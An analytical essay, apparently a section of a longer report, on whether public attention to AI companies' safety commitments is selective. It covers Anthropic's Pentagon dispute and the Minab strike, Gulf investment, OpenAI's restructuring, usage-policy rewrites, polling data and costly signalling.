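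Anthropic's limit on surveillance is stricter than US law. American agencies can legally buy location records, browsing histories and financial data from commercial brokers. Until recently they struggled to use so much material, but a capable model can combine it into detailed profiles of millions of people. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for contract language against the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information. The Pentagon refused, according to the Internet Governance Project. The dispute was therefore over a practice that "all lawful purposes" would have allowed.

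Anthropic's red line on mass surveillance covers only people in the United States, and Amodei has said that the company supports lawful foreign intelligence work. The red line also doesn't forbid surveillance of individual Americans, and Anthropic hasn't published a number or a test for when surveillance becomes "mass".

The restriction on weapons also covers only fully autonomous ones, which Amodei describes as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both choosing and attacking targets. By this definition, a weapon is not fully autonomous if a model recommends a target and an officer approves it. Amodei has called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy.

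He doesn't reject fully autonomous weapons in principle either, as Fortune noted. He argues that today's models aren't reliable enough to run them. If Anthropic decides in a few years that its models are reliable enough, it could drop this red line without contradicting anything it has said. The objection to mass surveillance rests on democratic values, so better models wouldn't remove it.

The Internet Governance Project calls the term "fully autonomous weapons" imprecise and says that no such weapons exist. The first point is fair, but the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person must approve each attack. Anthropic's restriction could therefore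 exclude weapons that US policy would permit.

The largest gap in the red line is what counts as a human decision. A person must make the final choice, but the red line doesn't specify how long they must spend on it, what information they must see, or how often they must disagree with the machine. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told The Next Web that faster targeting could reduce the human decision to little more than a "rubber stamp".

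### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026 two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. It said there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises these findings.

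The US military continued to use Claude in the Iran campaign even though President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products the day before. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that helped US forces choose targets and that grew out of the programme Google had left in 2018.

In a Bloomberg interview in June, Emily Chang asked Amodei about Claude's role in the strike. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said, "We don't know exactly how these models were used." According to NewsTimes, he added that this use "doesn't even violate our red lines". Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) quotes his reason: "a human made that final call, not Claude."

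Amodei was probably right about the red lines. Nobody has produced evidence that a machine launched the attack, and Anthropic had never ruled out targeting foreign sites with human approval. But he said he believed the principle of human decision "was obeyed here", and The Next Web objected that he couldn't know this if he didn't know how the military had used the model. He could have been relying on what military officials had told the company, or on general knowledge of how the US approves strikes, but neither would verify that the principle was followed in this case.

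It is less clear whether the use complied with Anthropic's wider rules. An ordinary customer who used Claude for battlefield management would break the usage policy. The Pentagon's contract may have allowed it, and if so there was no violation, but the public would need to see the contract to be sure.

#### What is known about Claude's part

Early reports attributed the Iran school strike to human error and old data. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who said that analysts had missed public information about the school and changes visible in satellite images. According to Futurism, the New York Times reported a preliminary finding that officers had built the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder's *The US military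 used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst did flag changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people planning the strike.

In a later investigation, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to the software. Sources involved in the military's internal review said that records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then listed it among its recommended targets. They also said that some US Central Command staff trusted the system's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff to cuts, never assessed the site.

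The two accounts are compatible. Somebody failed to update a record, the software passed the error on, and the people who should have caught it didn't. "A human made the final call" is also a weak defence of the system, because the human review failed too.

None of this establishes what Claude did. Maven has several components, and reports disagree about what each does. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents for the platform. The New York Times' sources said that it helps "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, though this may credit one component with the output of the whole platform. EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's findings attributes the recommendation of the school to Maven and doesn't mention Claude. Claude may have summarised a file on the Minab site, helped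 to rank the site, or had nothing to do with it.

The Pentagon could clear up much of this by publishing its inquiry. It hadn't done so by late October, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that the question of AI's involvement distracts from the real fault, a deeply flawed process for selecting targets. That seems right as an account of the strike, but AI's involvement still matters for judging Anthropic, because the company chose to supply a model for this kind of work and decided which uses to rule out.

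Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. We can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on each target, because many reviewers can work at once and planners had prepared some targets long before. But Anthropic's red line would permit 1,000 strikes in one hour, provided that a person approved them.

If, as Amodei admitted, Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude on classified networks, it also can't see whether the military respects the red lines there. Anthropic can train the model to refuse some requests, but it can sue over a breach of contract only after finding out about it.

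### Anthropic and Gulf investors

In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a Slack message from Amodei to Anthropic's staff. He said the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and admitted that this would probably enrich dictators. "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote. The leak made the decision public before Anthropic had announced any such investment.

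Amodei's main reason for seeking investment from the Middle East was that he thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more available to invest. He wanted the investments to be purely financial and give investors no control, but acknowledged that the hope of further funding could give them some soft power over the company.

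He distinguished taking Gulf money from building large data centres in the Gulf, which he still opposed because it would give authoritarian governments part of the AI supply chain. The distinction makes sense because a government can seize a data centre on its own territory, whereas an investor with a small stake and no board seat has little leverage beyond refusing to invest again.

Amodei also argued that it is consistent to want a rule that would bind everyone and then, if the rule fails and everyone else goes ahead, to reluctantly do the same. OpenAI and xAI had already taken money from Gulf funds. Seven months after Amodei made this argument, Anthropic used very similar reasoning to drop its general pause commitment. The argument is often sound, but it makes Anthropic's restraint in these areas depend on its competitors' restraint, and people who admired the company for acting differently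 should take that into account.

The investments soon followed, and Anthropic named the investors in its funding announcements. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion round in September 2025. In February 2026, MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, was one of the lead investors in a $30 billion round, and the Qatari fund invested again. The announcements didn't include the size of each stake.

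Anthropic doesn't seem to have broken a promise here. The closest it came to making one was in March 2024, when the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling its shares in Anthropic. CNBC, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer over national security concerns but had no plans to object to other sovereign funds, including the UAE's Mubadala. A company owned by Mubadala then bought almost $500 million of the shares. The Emirati fund therefore held a stake in Anthropic well before the memo, although the payment went to FTX's creditors and not to Anthropic.

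With this decision, Anthropic itself began asking for money from autocracies. Amodei had not pledged to refuse such money, but the decision may disappoint people who took his warnings about autocracies as a promise that he would.

### OpenAI's profit cap and the word "safely"

OpenAI, by contrast, had made a specific promise about money. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said that everything above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled its for-profit arm. It reasoned that human-level AI might generate more wealth than any company ever had, and that most of this wealth should go to the public.

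In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove its cap on investors' returns and switch to ordinary shares. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AI project might dominate, but not in a world with many successful AI companies. OpenAI also needed far more capital than it had expected in 2019, and investors generally prefer uncapped shares.

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft got about 27%.

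Whether the public lost out depends on how much money OpenAI makes. Under the old structure, the non-profit might have received little or nothing unless investors reached their caps. It now owns about a quarter of the company whatever happens. But the caps were written for the case in which OpenAI became as valuable as its founders had once imagined. In that case, they would have sent nearly all of the additional wealth to the non-profit, and now most of it will go to shareholders.

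The restructuring weakened the funding promise, and it received unusually close scrutiny. OpenAI had also planned to remove the non-profit's control, but dropped this plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the conversion in court. The attorneys general also obtained some safety conditions. The company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, and a committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model. These conditions are probably stronger than anything in OpenAI's voluntary policies, because state officials can enforce them.

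The change to OpenAI's mission statement got much less scrutiny at the time. In its tax return for 2023, the non-profit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024, filed in November 2025, drops both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and says the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI didn't announce the edit. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profit governance at Tufts University, drew attention to it in an article for The Conversation in February 2026.

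Deleting "safely" from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax return probably matters less than it sounds. The edit brought the statement into line with the company's better-known 2018 Charter, which gives the mission in almost the same words, without "safely", and then says OpenAI will try to build "safe and beneficial" AI. A mission statement in a tax return also doesn't require any specific action, so nobody could show that OpenAI had breached it. The missing word makes a much simpler story than the loss of the profit cap, even though the deletion may have changed nothing and the loss of the cap redirected a potentially enormous amount of money.

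### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has put some of its safety claims into a document with legal consequences. Under US securities law, investors can sue a company if its registration statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission. The usual protection for forecasts doesn't cover a company's first public sale of shares, though courts tend to excuse predictions that come with clear warnings.

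This may explain why Anthropic used the filing to announce that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Meeting the threshold can lead to outside reviews and sometimes product delays, so a company that hid this from investors would be taking a legal risk.

The disclosure broke no promise, and it gives outsiders a new source of information that Anthropic has a strong reason to keep accurate. But securities law protects investors from being misled about a commitment without requiring the company to keep it. If Anthropic accurately tells investors that it can revise its scaling policy, it can then weaken the policy without misleading them.

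Shareholders may oppose a pause because it would cost them money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally put safety ahead of profit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between the two, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public who relied on a safety commitment but owns no shares can't bring that suit.

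## What the public noticed in three episodes of 2026

Within four days in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment and lost a Pentagon contract because it wouldn't give up its red lines. Companies rarely make a large concession and a conspicuous refusal so close together, so the public response is a good place to look for selective salience. An endorsement of slower AI development in September and a rewrite of Anthropic's usage policy in October raise the problem of selective salience in different forms.

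### The week of 24 February

- 24 February (Tuesday): version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect, without the general pause commitment.
- Late February: Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader access to Claude or lose its $200 million contract. Anthropic kept its two red lines.
- 27 February (Friday): President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and it lost the contract. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later.
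- 28 February (Saturday): Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States.
- Early March: the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.
- By June: Anthropic had won a court order in California but failed to get one in Washington.

TIME, CNN and other outlets reported that Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, so anyone who followed AI news closely could have known about both events. Digiday's *In graphic detail*, an article on how the dispute affected Anthropic's business, also said the company had "quietly loosened" its commitments. It concluded that the public was responding to the visible fight rather than to fine print it couldn't see.

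That sentence sums up the claim about selective salience, but "quietly" is wrong because Anthropic announced the change. Digiday's figures also measure only how people responded to the fight, not how many had heard about the fine print.

The news that weekend probably helped people remember the refusal. US forces were striking Iran with a targeting system that included Claude, so reporters covering the war had much more reason to bring up the dispute again than to mention the pause commitment.

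### Downloads and sentiment

Claude gained many users quickly. Digiday cites Similarweb, a company that estimates app and web traffic, for 185,510 downloads of Claude on 1 March, about 76,000 (69%) more than the day before. ChatGPT's downloads rose by about 11,000, or less than 4%. Claude's increase since before the dispute may have been larger, because the day before was already the Saturday on which it took first place.

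ChatGPT nevertheless had 312,210 downloads on 1 March, about two-thirds more than Claude. This seems to conflict with Claude's first place on Apple's chart of free apps, which Digiday cites. The most likely explanation is that the chart covers only Apple devices, while Similarweb's download figures may include Android phones.

Sensor Tower, another firm that tracks apps, found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled, rising by 295%, after OpenAI signed its deal. Digiday doesn't give the starting number, so we can't tell how many people left. ChatGPT had around 900 million users at the time, and uninstalls could quadruple without changing that total much.

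The dispute was also not the only reason for Claude's rise. The app ranked 131st on Apple's chart on 30 January but spent most of February in the top 20, so most of the climb came before Anthropic lost its contract. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* pointed to several product launches that had made Claude popular with businesses. Some people who called for a boycott of ChatGPT did so citing the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, donated to a political committee supporting Trump, so they might have switched even if Anthropic had set no red lines.

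Most people who switched can't have compared the two companies' contracts, which the public couldn't read in full. Axios reported at the time that the Pentagon had agreed to red lines for OpenAI similar to Anthropic's. If people had believed this and cared mainly about the terms, they would have had little reason to prefer Claude. They may have doubted OpenAI's account, or reacted to seeing one company refuse and another step in hours later.

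Digiday also credits the refusal with winning enterprise deals, but the evidence for this is weaker. It cites data from Ramp, a company that processes business spending, showing that 56% of organisations paying for generative AI used Anthropic in March 2026, up from 29% a year earlier. Claude's share of the US market for chatbot apps also rose, from 1.5% in August 2025 to 4% in February 2026. Nearly all of both periods had passed before the dispute came to a head.

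The best evidence in Digiday's article on public opinion comes from Pulsar, which scored how positively people talked about each company between 20 February and 4 March.

| | Before OpenAI's deal | After OpenAI's deal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 61.2 | 63.9 | +2.7 |
| OpenAI | 55.5 | 49.3 | −6.2 |
| Anthropic's lead | 5.7 | 14.6 | +8.9 |

Digiday gives Anthropic's initial lead over OpenAI as 4 points, but the lead was 5.7 points by Digiday's own scores. It then grew by 8.9 points. About 70% of that growth came from the drop in OpenAI's score, so the public seems to have punished OpenAI more than it rewarded Anthropic.

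This only roughly fits the asymmetry between broken and kept promises in research on election pledges, since OpenAI hadn't broken any commitment still in force. The download figures fit less well, because Claude clearly gained from the episode. Some of that gain probably came from people who wanted to leave ChatGPT and needed an alternative.

Pulsar's scores also can't show how people reacted to the dropped pause commitment. Anthropic dropped it on the fifth day of Pulsar's tracking period, so the score from before OpenAI's deal covers days before and after the change. Daily scores would show whether opinion of Anthropic dipped on 24 or 25 February. Digiday gives no sample size or margin of error, and a movement of 2.7 points could be noise.

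### What voters told pollsters

Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. After reading a description of the dispute, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth, while 21% weren't sure.

| | Anthropic | Hegseth |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 47% | 31% |
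| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
| Independents | 60% | 17% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% |
| Military families | 44% | 35% |

Republicans sided with Hegseth by more than four to one, so Change Research was misleading when it wrote that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines, though the degree varies". Differing views on autonomous weapons can't easily explain the 64-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. Many respondents probably took the side of the politicians they already supported, especially after the president had attacked Anthropic as left-wing.

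Some Republicans may have had reasons other than loyalty to Trump. Trump voters who left comments often argued that a company that signs a defence contract should let the government use its technology freely.

The survey also asked what should happen in general if a company doesn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes. Of respondents, 42% would let the company decide, 23% wanted the two sides to compromise, and 17% would let the military use the software regardless. Support for Anthropic in the specific dispute was only five points higher than support for letting companies decide in general. The questions offered different options, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of Anthropic's support came from people who would have backed any company in its position.

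The poll can't show whether voters judged Anthropic selectively. The pollsters described the dispute to everyone, so the answers don't show how many people had noticed it beforehand. The published summary includes no question about the pause commitment. A voter could also know about both events, think Anthropic was wrong to drop the pause commitment, and still side with it against Hegseth because they preferred its position on surveillance.

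A better test would first ask people whether they had heard of each event, then tell a random half about the dropped pause commitment and ask everyone to rate Anthropic's safety record. If the informed half gave much lower ratings, many people had been giving Anthropic credit for a promise it no longer made. If the ratings were about the same, most people either knew already or didn't think the pause commitment mattered much. The answers to the first question would help distinguish these two explanations.

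Without a test like that, the February figures show only that Anthropic's widely covered concession didn't stop Claude from reaching the top of the charts four days later. People may have missed the news, forgotten it, or decided that the red lines were more important.

### The September statements on pace

On 12 September 2026, leaders of four rival AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development. The pledge experiments suggest that people can easily take a statement like this as a promise, even if nobody could check it.

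Endorsing a slower pace doesn't commit a company to anything specific. A commitment would have to specify what the company will slow down (training, release or both), by how much, and whether it will do so alone or only if others do too. It would also need to be in a dated document, so outsiders could tell a breach from a later revision. A chief executive who says the industry should move more slowly can keep his own company at full speed without contradicting himself, because he may mean that all companies should slow down together.

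The conditional commitments in Anthropic's scaling policy show how much an endorsement can differ from a binding rule. The company promises to match its competitors' precautions only if they show what they have done to make their models safe. Even if every competitor publicly supported a slower pace, that wouldn't trigger the promise.

A joint statement also does little to help the public tell companies apart. If four leaders endorse the same thing on the same day, a company that means it gets the same credit as one that doesn't. The public would see a difference only later, if one company delayed a model and the others didn't.

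### The October rewrite of Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic published a new usage policy on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November. Many of the headlines were about one line, which forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026), Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) and The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* all led with this rule.

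Two other reports had different changes in their headlines. *Anthropic更新2026年AI使用政策 禁止利用Claude开发武器* (观点新媒体, 2026), in Chinese, focused on the ban on developing weapons. *Anthropic змінює політику використання, щоб заборонити втручання у вибори* (Сизов, 2026), in Ukrainian, focused on election interference, although Сизов added that the cruelty rule was probably attracting the most attention. Five headlines aren't enough to measure coverage, which would take a count of articles in a news database such as GDELT or Media Cloud, sorted by which change each article led with.

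The cruelty rule is the last of nine items in a section mostly about harm to people, such as bullying and the promotion of self-harm. Anthropic said the rule applies only in extreme cases, where users repeatedly mistreat a model for no apparent purpose. It doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research.

This rule understandably stood out, because few people would expect a company to protect its software from insults. It is harder to say whether the rule was also less important than the other changes. It affects very few users, but someone who thinks AI models may be able to suffer could reasonably care about it more than about any rule on journalism.

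#### What became looser and what became tighter

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the changes as "intended to clarify existing rules", but some of them did much more than clarify.

| Subject | Text from September 2025 | Text from November 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election targeting | No personalised vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data | No such rule, though bans on deceiving voters remain | Looser |
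| Journalism | Automatic publishing counts as high-risk and requires human review and disclosure | Not on the high-risk list | Looser |
| Surveillance | No tracking of a person's location, emotional state or communication without consent | Also names property, online activity, associations and data collected earlier | Tighter |
| Criminal justice | No making "determinations" | No making or suggesting decisions, including whether to investigate someone | Tighter |
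| Weapons | No producing, modifying or designing them | Also no testing them, and no software for aiming or firing them | Tighter |
| Enforcement | Anthropic may act if it learns of a violation | Anthropic may act if it suspects one | Tighter for customers |

**Election targeting.** Under the September 2025 text, a campaign couldn't use Claude to write each voter a different message based on their age, shopping habits and voting record. Rijo's article for the marketing trade, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026), pointed out that this rule is gone. A campaign can now apparently send such messages as long as it doesn't deceive anyone or break privacy law.

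Two other clauses might still restrict honest political targeting. One forbids building profiles of people for sale or disclosure without their agreement, but only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy", and honest targeting is no longer a prohibited use. The other forbids targeting a person without consent by monitoring their online activities, including through data collected earlier. A strict reader could apply it to a campaign that studies voters' browsing histories. Anthropic could settle this by stating in one sentence whether political targeting counts as surveillance.

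Anthropic's June 2024 policy forbade promoting any candidate, party or position, and any lobbying to influence officials. In 2025 the company loosened its rules to allow honest advocacy but kept a ban on targeting, which it dropped in 2026. There's a reasonable case for each step, because campaigns have tailored leaflets to different voters for decades and the clearest harm comes from deception. But a model can tailor a message to every voter in a country at very little cost, and the old ban was a useful precaution against that.

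The new text took effect nine days after the US midterm elections of 3 November. The ban on targeting therefore stayed in force throughout the campaign, so the timing doesn't support a cynical reading. Any stricter election rules also came too late for the midterms. The line under Shanklin's headline, which said that Anthropic was "tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms", could easily have misled readers.

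**Journalism.** Since at least June 2024, Anthropic had treated the automatic publication of media content as high-risk. Publishers had to disclose their use of AI and have a qualified person review the material first. Those requirements no longer apply to journalism as such. A news site can now publish articles by Claude without an editor reading them, as long as they aren't false or misleading.

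Some protection remains, because the new text forbids fake media outlets and fake personas that mislead people about who wrote something. A site that invented a human reporter to sign Claude's articles would probably break that rule, but it might not if it published the articles under its own name without mentioning AI.

**Surveillance.** Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* quotes parts of the old section, which had already frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration authorities. The new section is stricter because it covers "analysis of previously collected data", so a customer can't avoid the rule by buying location records from a broker instead of following someone in real time. Anthropic and the Pentagon had argued over a similar practice in February. A government contract can still change these restrictions.

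Over a longer period the direction is less clear. The 2024 policy banned every official use by law enforcement except back-office work and the search for missing persons. The new one bans making or suggesting decisions in criminal cases, and any law enforcement use that impairs people's liberties or rights. But it explicitly allows police and courts to use it for legal research and analysis. The ban on scoring people for their trustworthiness or social behaviour had no exceptions in 2024. It now applies only to scoring "without notification or their consent", which could mean that notifying people is enough or that they must also consent.

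The new text on weapons is much more detailed than the old one. It names mounting weapons on drones, producing material for nuclear bombs, and altering germs to spread more easily or resist treatment. Some of this was arguably forbidden already, since putting a gun on a drone is designing a weapon. The clause on operating weapons software goes further, because a customer could operate such software without designing anything.

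Anthropic also rewrote its rules for high-risk uses. The old list had seven broad categories, and the new one has eleven areas in which a qualified person must review the model's advice or decision, including credit, hiring and immigration status. There are exceptions for favorable decisions, so an insurer can pay a claim in full without human review. A separate set of rules covers machines that act on Claude's output without human approval. For example, if Claude steers a vehicle where people may be present, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time.

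#### Who noticed the looser rules

Apart from the cruelty rule, headlines and summaries in the general coverage mostly described the update as new restrictions. Tech Times UK mentioned added safeguards for elections, weapons and surveillance. The Chinese and Ukrainian reports also described stricter rules. These descriptions were accurate about most of the update, but a reader who saw only them wouldn't have learned that Anthropic had relaxed anything.

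Rijo was the exception and put both of the looser rules directly under the headline. Marketers and publishers need to know what they may now do, so a journalist who writes for them has a practical reason, which general readers lack, to compare the old text with the new one. This looks like attention guided more by people's goals than by whatever stands out, although even Rijo's article led with a new prohibition.

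An automatic summary was selective too. *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development* comes from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms and summarises the changes. Its automatic summary of the October update covered weapons and enforcement but left out election targeting and journalism. The summary mentioned that Anthropic could now issue warnings, but not that it could now act on suspicion alone. ConductAtlas also reported that the policy "now explicitly prohibits weapons development", even though its own archive contains the earlier ban.

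### The tightening that Anthropic didn't announce

With the previous update, in August 2025, Anthropic announced looser rules on politics but didn't mention that it was tightening its rules on weapons. This was almost the reverse of the pattern that critics expect.

Anthropic explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that its broad ban on campaign content had got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It also said that its requirements for high-risk uses applied only when a model's output reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses, and called this a clarification. But the 2024 text had also covered "decisions made about an individual", which could include decisions one company makes for another, such as screening job applicants. The 2026 text clearly covers such decisions again.

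That August, the news article *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* compared the old and new policies and identified the change to the weapons clause. The old clause banned producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons and other systems designed to harm people. The new one named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with high-yield explosives, and also covered attempts to get round legal controls on buying weapons.

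The change mostly tightened the rules, but it removed the words "market" and "distribute", and the new clause banned acquiring weapons only where this was illegal. A shop that lawfully sells hunting rifles couldn't have used Claude to write its adverts under the old text, but apparently could under the new one. Naming specific weapons also added less than it seems, because the old ban on "dangerous materials" designed to cause harm already covered nerve gas.

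That may be why Anthropic left the change out of its announcement. It had little to gain by hiding a stricter rule on nerve gas, so the simplest explanation is that it considered the new wording a detail.

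## Whether uneven attention leads to wrong verdicts

Uneven attention does no harm if the neglected commitments don't matter, or if they point to the same verdict as the famous ones. The claim that selective salience misleads people therefore needs four premises:

1. Press and public attend to only a few of a company's commitments.
2. Some of the neglected commitments matter about as much.
3. People's verdicts on the company follow their attention.
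4. Giving the neglected commitments their proper weight would often change those verdicts.

If all four hold, many verdicts are wrong. There are serious objections to each of them.

### What a costly refusal shows

Someone who judges Anthropic mainly by its refusal of the Pentagon's terms may be using the best evidence available. Any company can easily publish a cautious policy, but few would give up a contract and provoke the government. Economists call such an action a costly signal. In Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers can infer an applicant's ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find degrees too hard to be worth the effort.

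The same reasoning works for a refusal. Suppose a company refuses a demand whenever

V + G > C

Here V is how much the company values the principle for its own sake, G is the goodwill and new business it expects to gain, and C is what it expects to lose. If G is small, only a company with a high V will refuse, so outsiders learn something about V from a refusal. If G is close to C, a company with no principles might refuse too.

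Take an observer who starts out thinking that a company is as likely to be principled as not. If principled companies would refuse 80% of the time and others 10%, seeing a refusal raises the observer's confidence to 89%. If the others would refuse 60% of the time because they expect good publicity, it rises only to 57%. (The percentages are invented.)

Anthropic did gain from its refusal, as Claude's rise to the top of the app charts showed. George Landrith, who had organised a letter urging the Pentagon to cancel the contract, called the outcome a "branding coup" in the Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*. But later gains affect the strength of the signal only if Anthropic expected them when it refused.

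The contract was a small loss for Anthropic. Its maximum value of $200 million was about 0.05% of the company's recent $380 billion valuation. The supply-chain designation was a much bigger threat. Before the Pentagon acted, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* that a designation could shut Anthropic out of large parts of the corporate market and might be fatal. The eventual designation applied only to the Pentagon's own use and to defence contracts, but Anthropic couldn't have known that in advance. It could have foreseen some public sympathy, but it's hard to believe it expected app downloads to make up for a loss on that scale.

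The refusal was therefore probably a costly signal. The next such refusal will be weaker evidence, because every AI company has now seen that customers can reward refusing.

Landrith also argued that Anthropic had refused nothing of substance, since mass surveillance is already illegal and the Pentagon disavows weapons that fire without human involvement. If the Pentagon wanted neither, Anthropic gave up very little by refusing them. But bulk collection of Americans' public data is legal, and the Pentagon had rejected contract language against it, so the two sides had a real disagreement, at least on surveillance.

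The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will hold these two red lines under pressure. Alexander drew a broader conclusion, writing that if Amodei was capable of "having a spine at all, in any situation", this made him more confident in Amodei's other decisions. Anthropic had recently said it was less than maximally worried about AI systems seeking power. Alexander took the refusal as a sign that this was an honest opinion, not an excuse to drop inconvenient safety work, and that the company might change its mind if the evidence changed.

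That inference is much weaker for pausing. Anthropic can turn away a customer and stay at the frontier, but it could lose its position there if it paused for long. Amodei regards this position as the source of the company's influence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October reply to critics in which he wrote that efforts to raise the industry's standards are "hugely more effective" when the company making them is at the frontier. A company that believes this could be sincere both in holding its red lines and in declining to pause.

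Anthropic also dropped its general pause commitment in the same week, which is more direct evidence. Policy text is easy to write, but removing a well-known promise draws criticism, and a company that never expected the promise to matter would have had little reason to remove it. The removal suggests that Anthropic thought the promise might one day bind it and didn't want that. Honesty may well have been a motive, but the removal is still better evidence than the Pentagon dispute of whether the company would pause.

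The conditional promise that remains may not add much. One of its two triggers requires Anthropic to have a clear lead. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects any lead to last less than a month.

The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held the model back for four months. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions Amodei cited were costly, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them. Even so, outsiders can learn more about the company's willingness to slow down from a four-month delay than from any dispute over surveillance.

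### Whether specialists' criticism reaches anyone else

Readers don't have to study scaling policies if they can rely on specialists who do, which is how most people judge whether a medicine is safe. Specialists did notice the changes. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, published in March by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, covered both the Pentagon dispute and the dropped pause commitment. It also reported that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a robust commitment against releasing models they judged highly dangerous. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* flagged the industry's turn to military work, including at companies that had once banned it.

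There's little sign that this criticism reached customers. CAIS reported in the same issue that more than a million people a day had recently been signing up for Anthropic's products. Customers did react against OpenAI, and the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) describes a #QuitGPT campaign on social media. But that campaign followed front-page news of OpenAI's Pentagon deal, not a specialist's reading of its scaling policy.

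CAIS published a statement attacking Anthropic's safety record the day before the company's shares began trading, so investors could have heard the criticism. The sale still raised more than $81 billion, a record, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, another issue of the CAIS newsletter. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day but closer to $1 trillion by late November. Neither change is much evidence of how investors judged Anthropic's safety. An investor could agree with every criticism and still buy the shares, perhaps because a company without a pause commitment is less likely to interrupt its growth.

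Many of the companies' employees are specialists. OpenAI's head of hardware resigned over the Pentagon deal, and almost forty employees of OpenAI and Google signed a court brief endorsing the concerns behind Anthropic's red lines. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026). These cases show that some employees look beyond the headline pledges. But Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and a few resignations can't show what the rest think.

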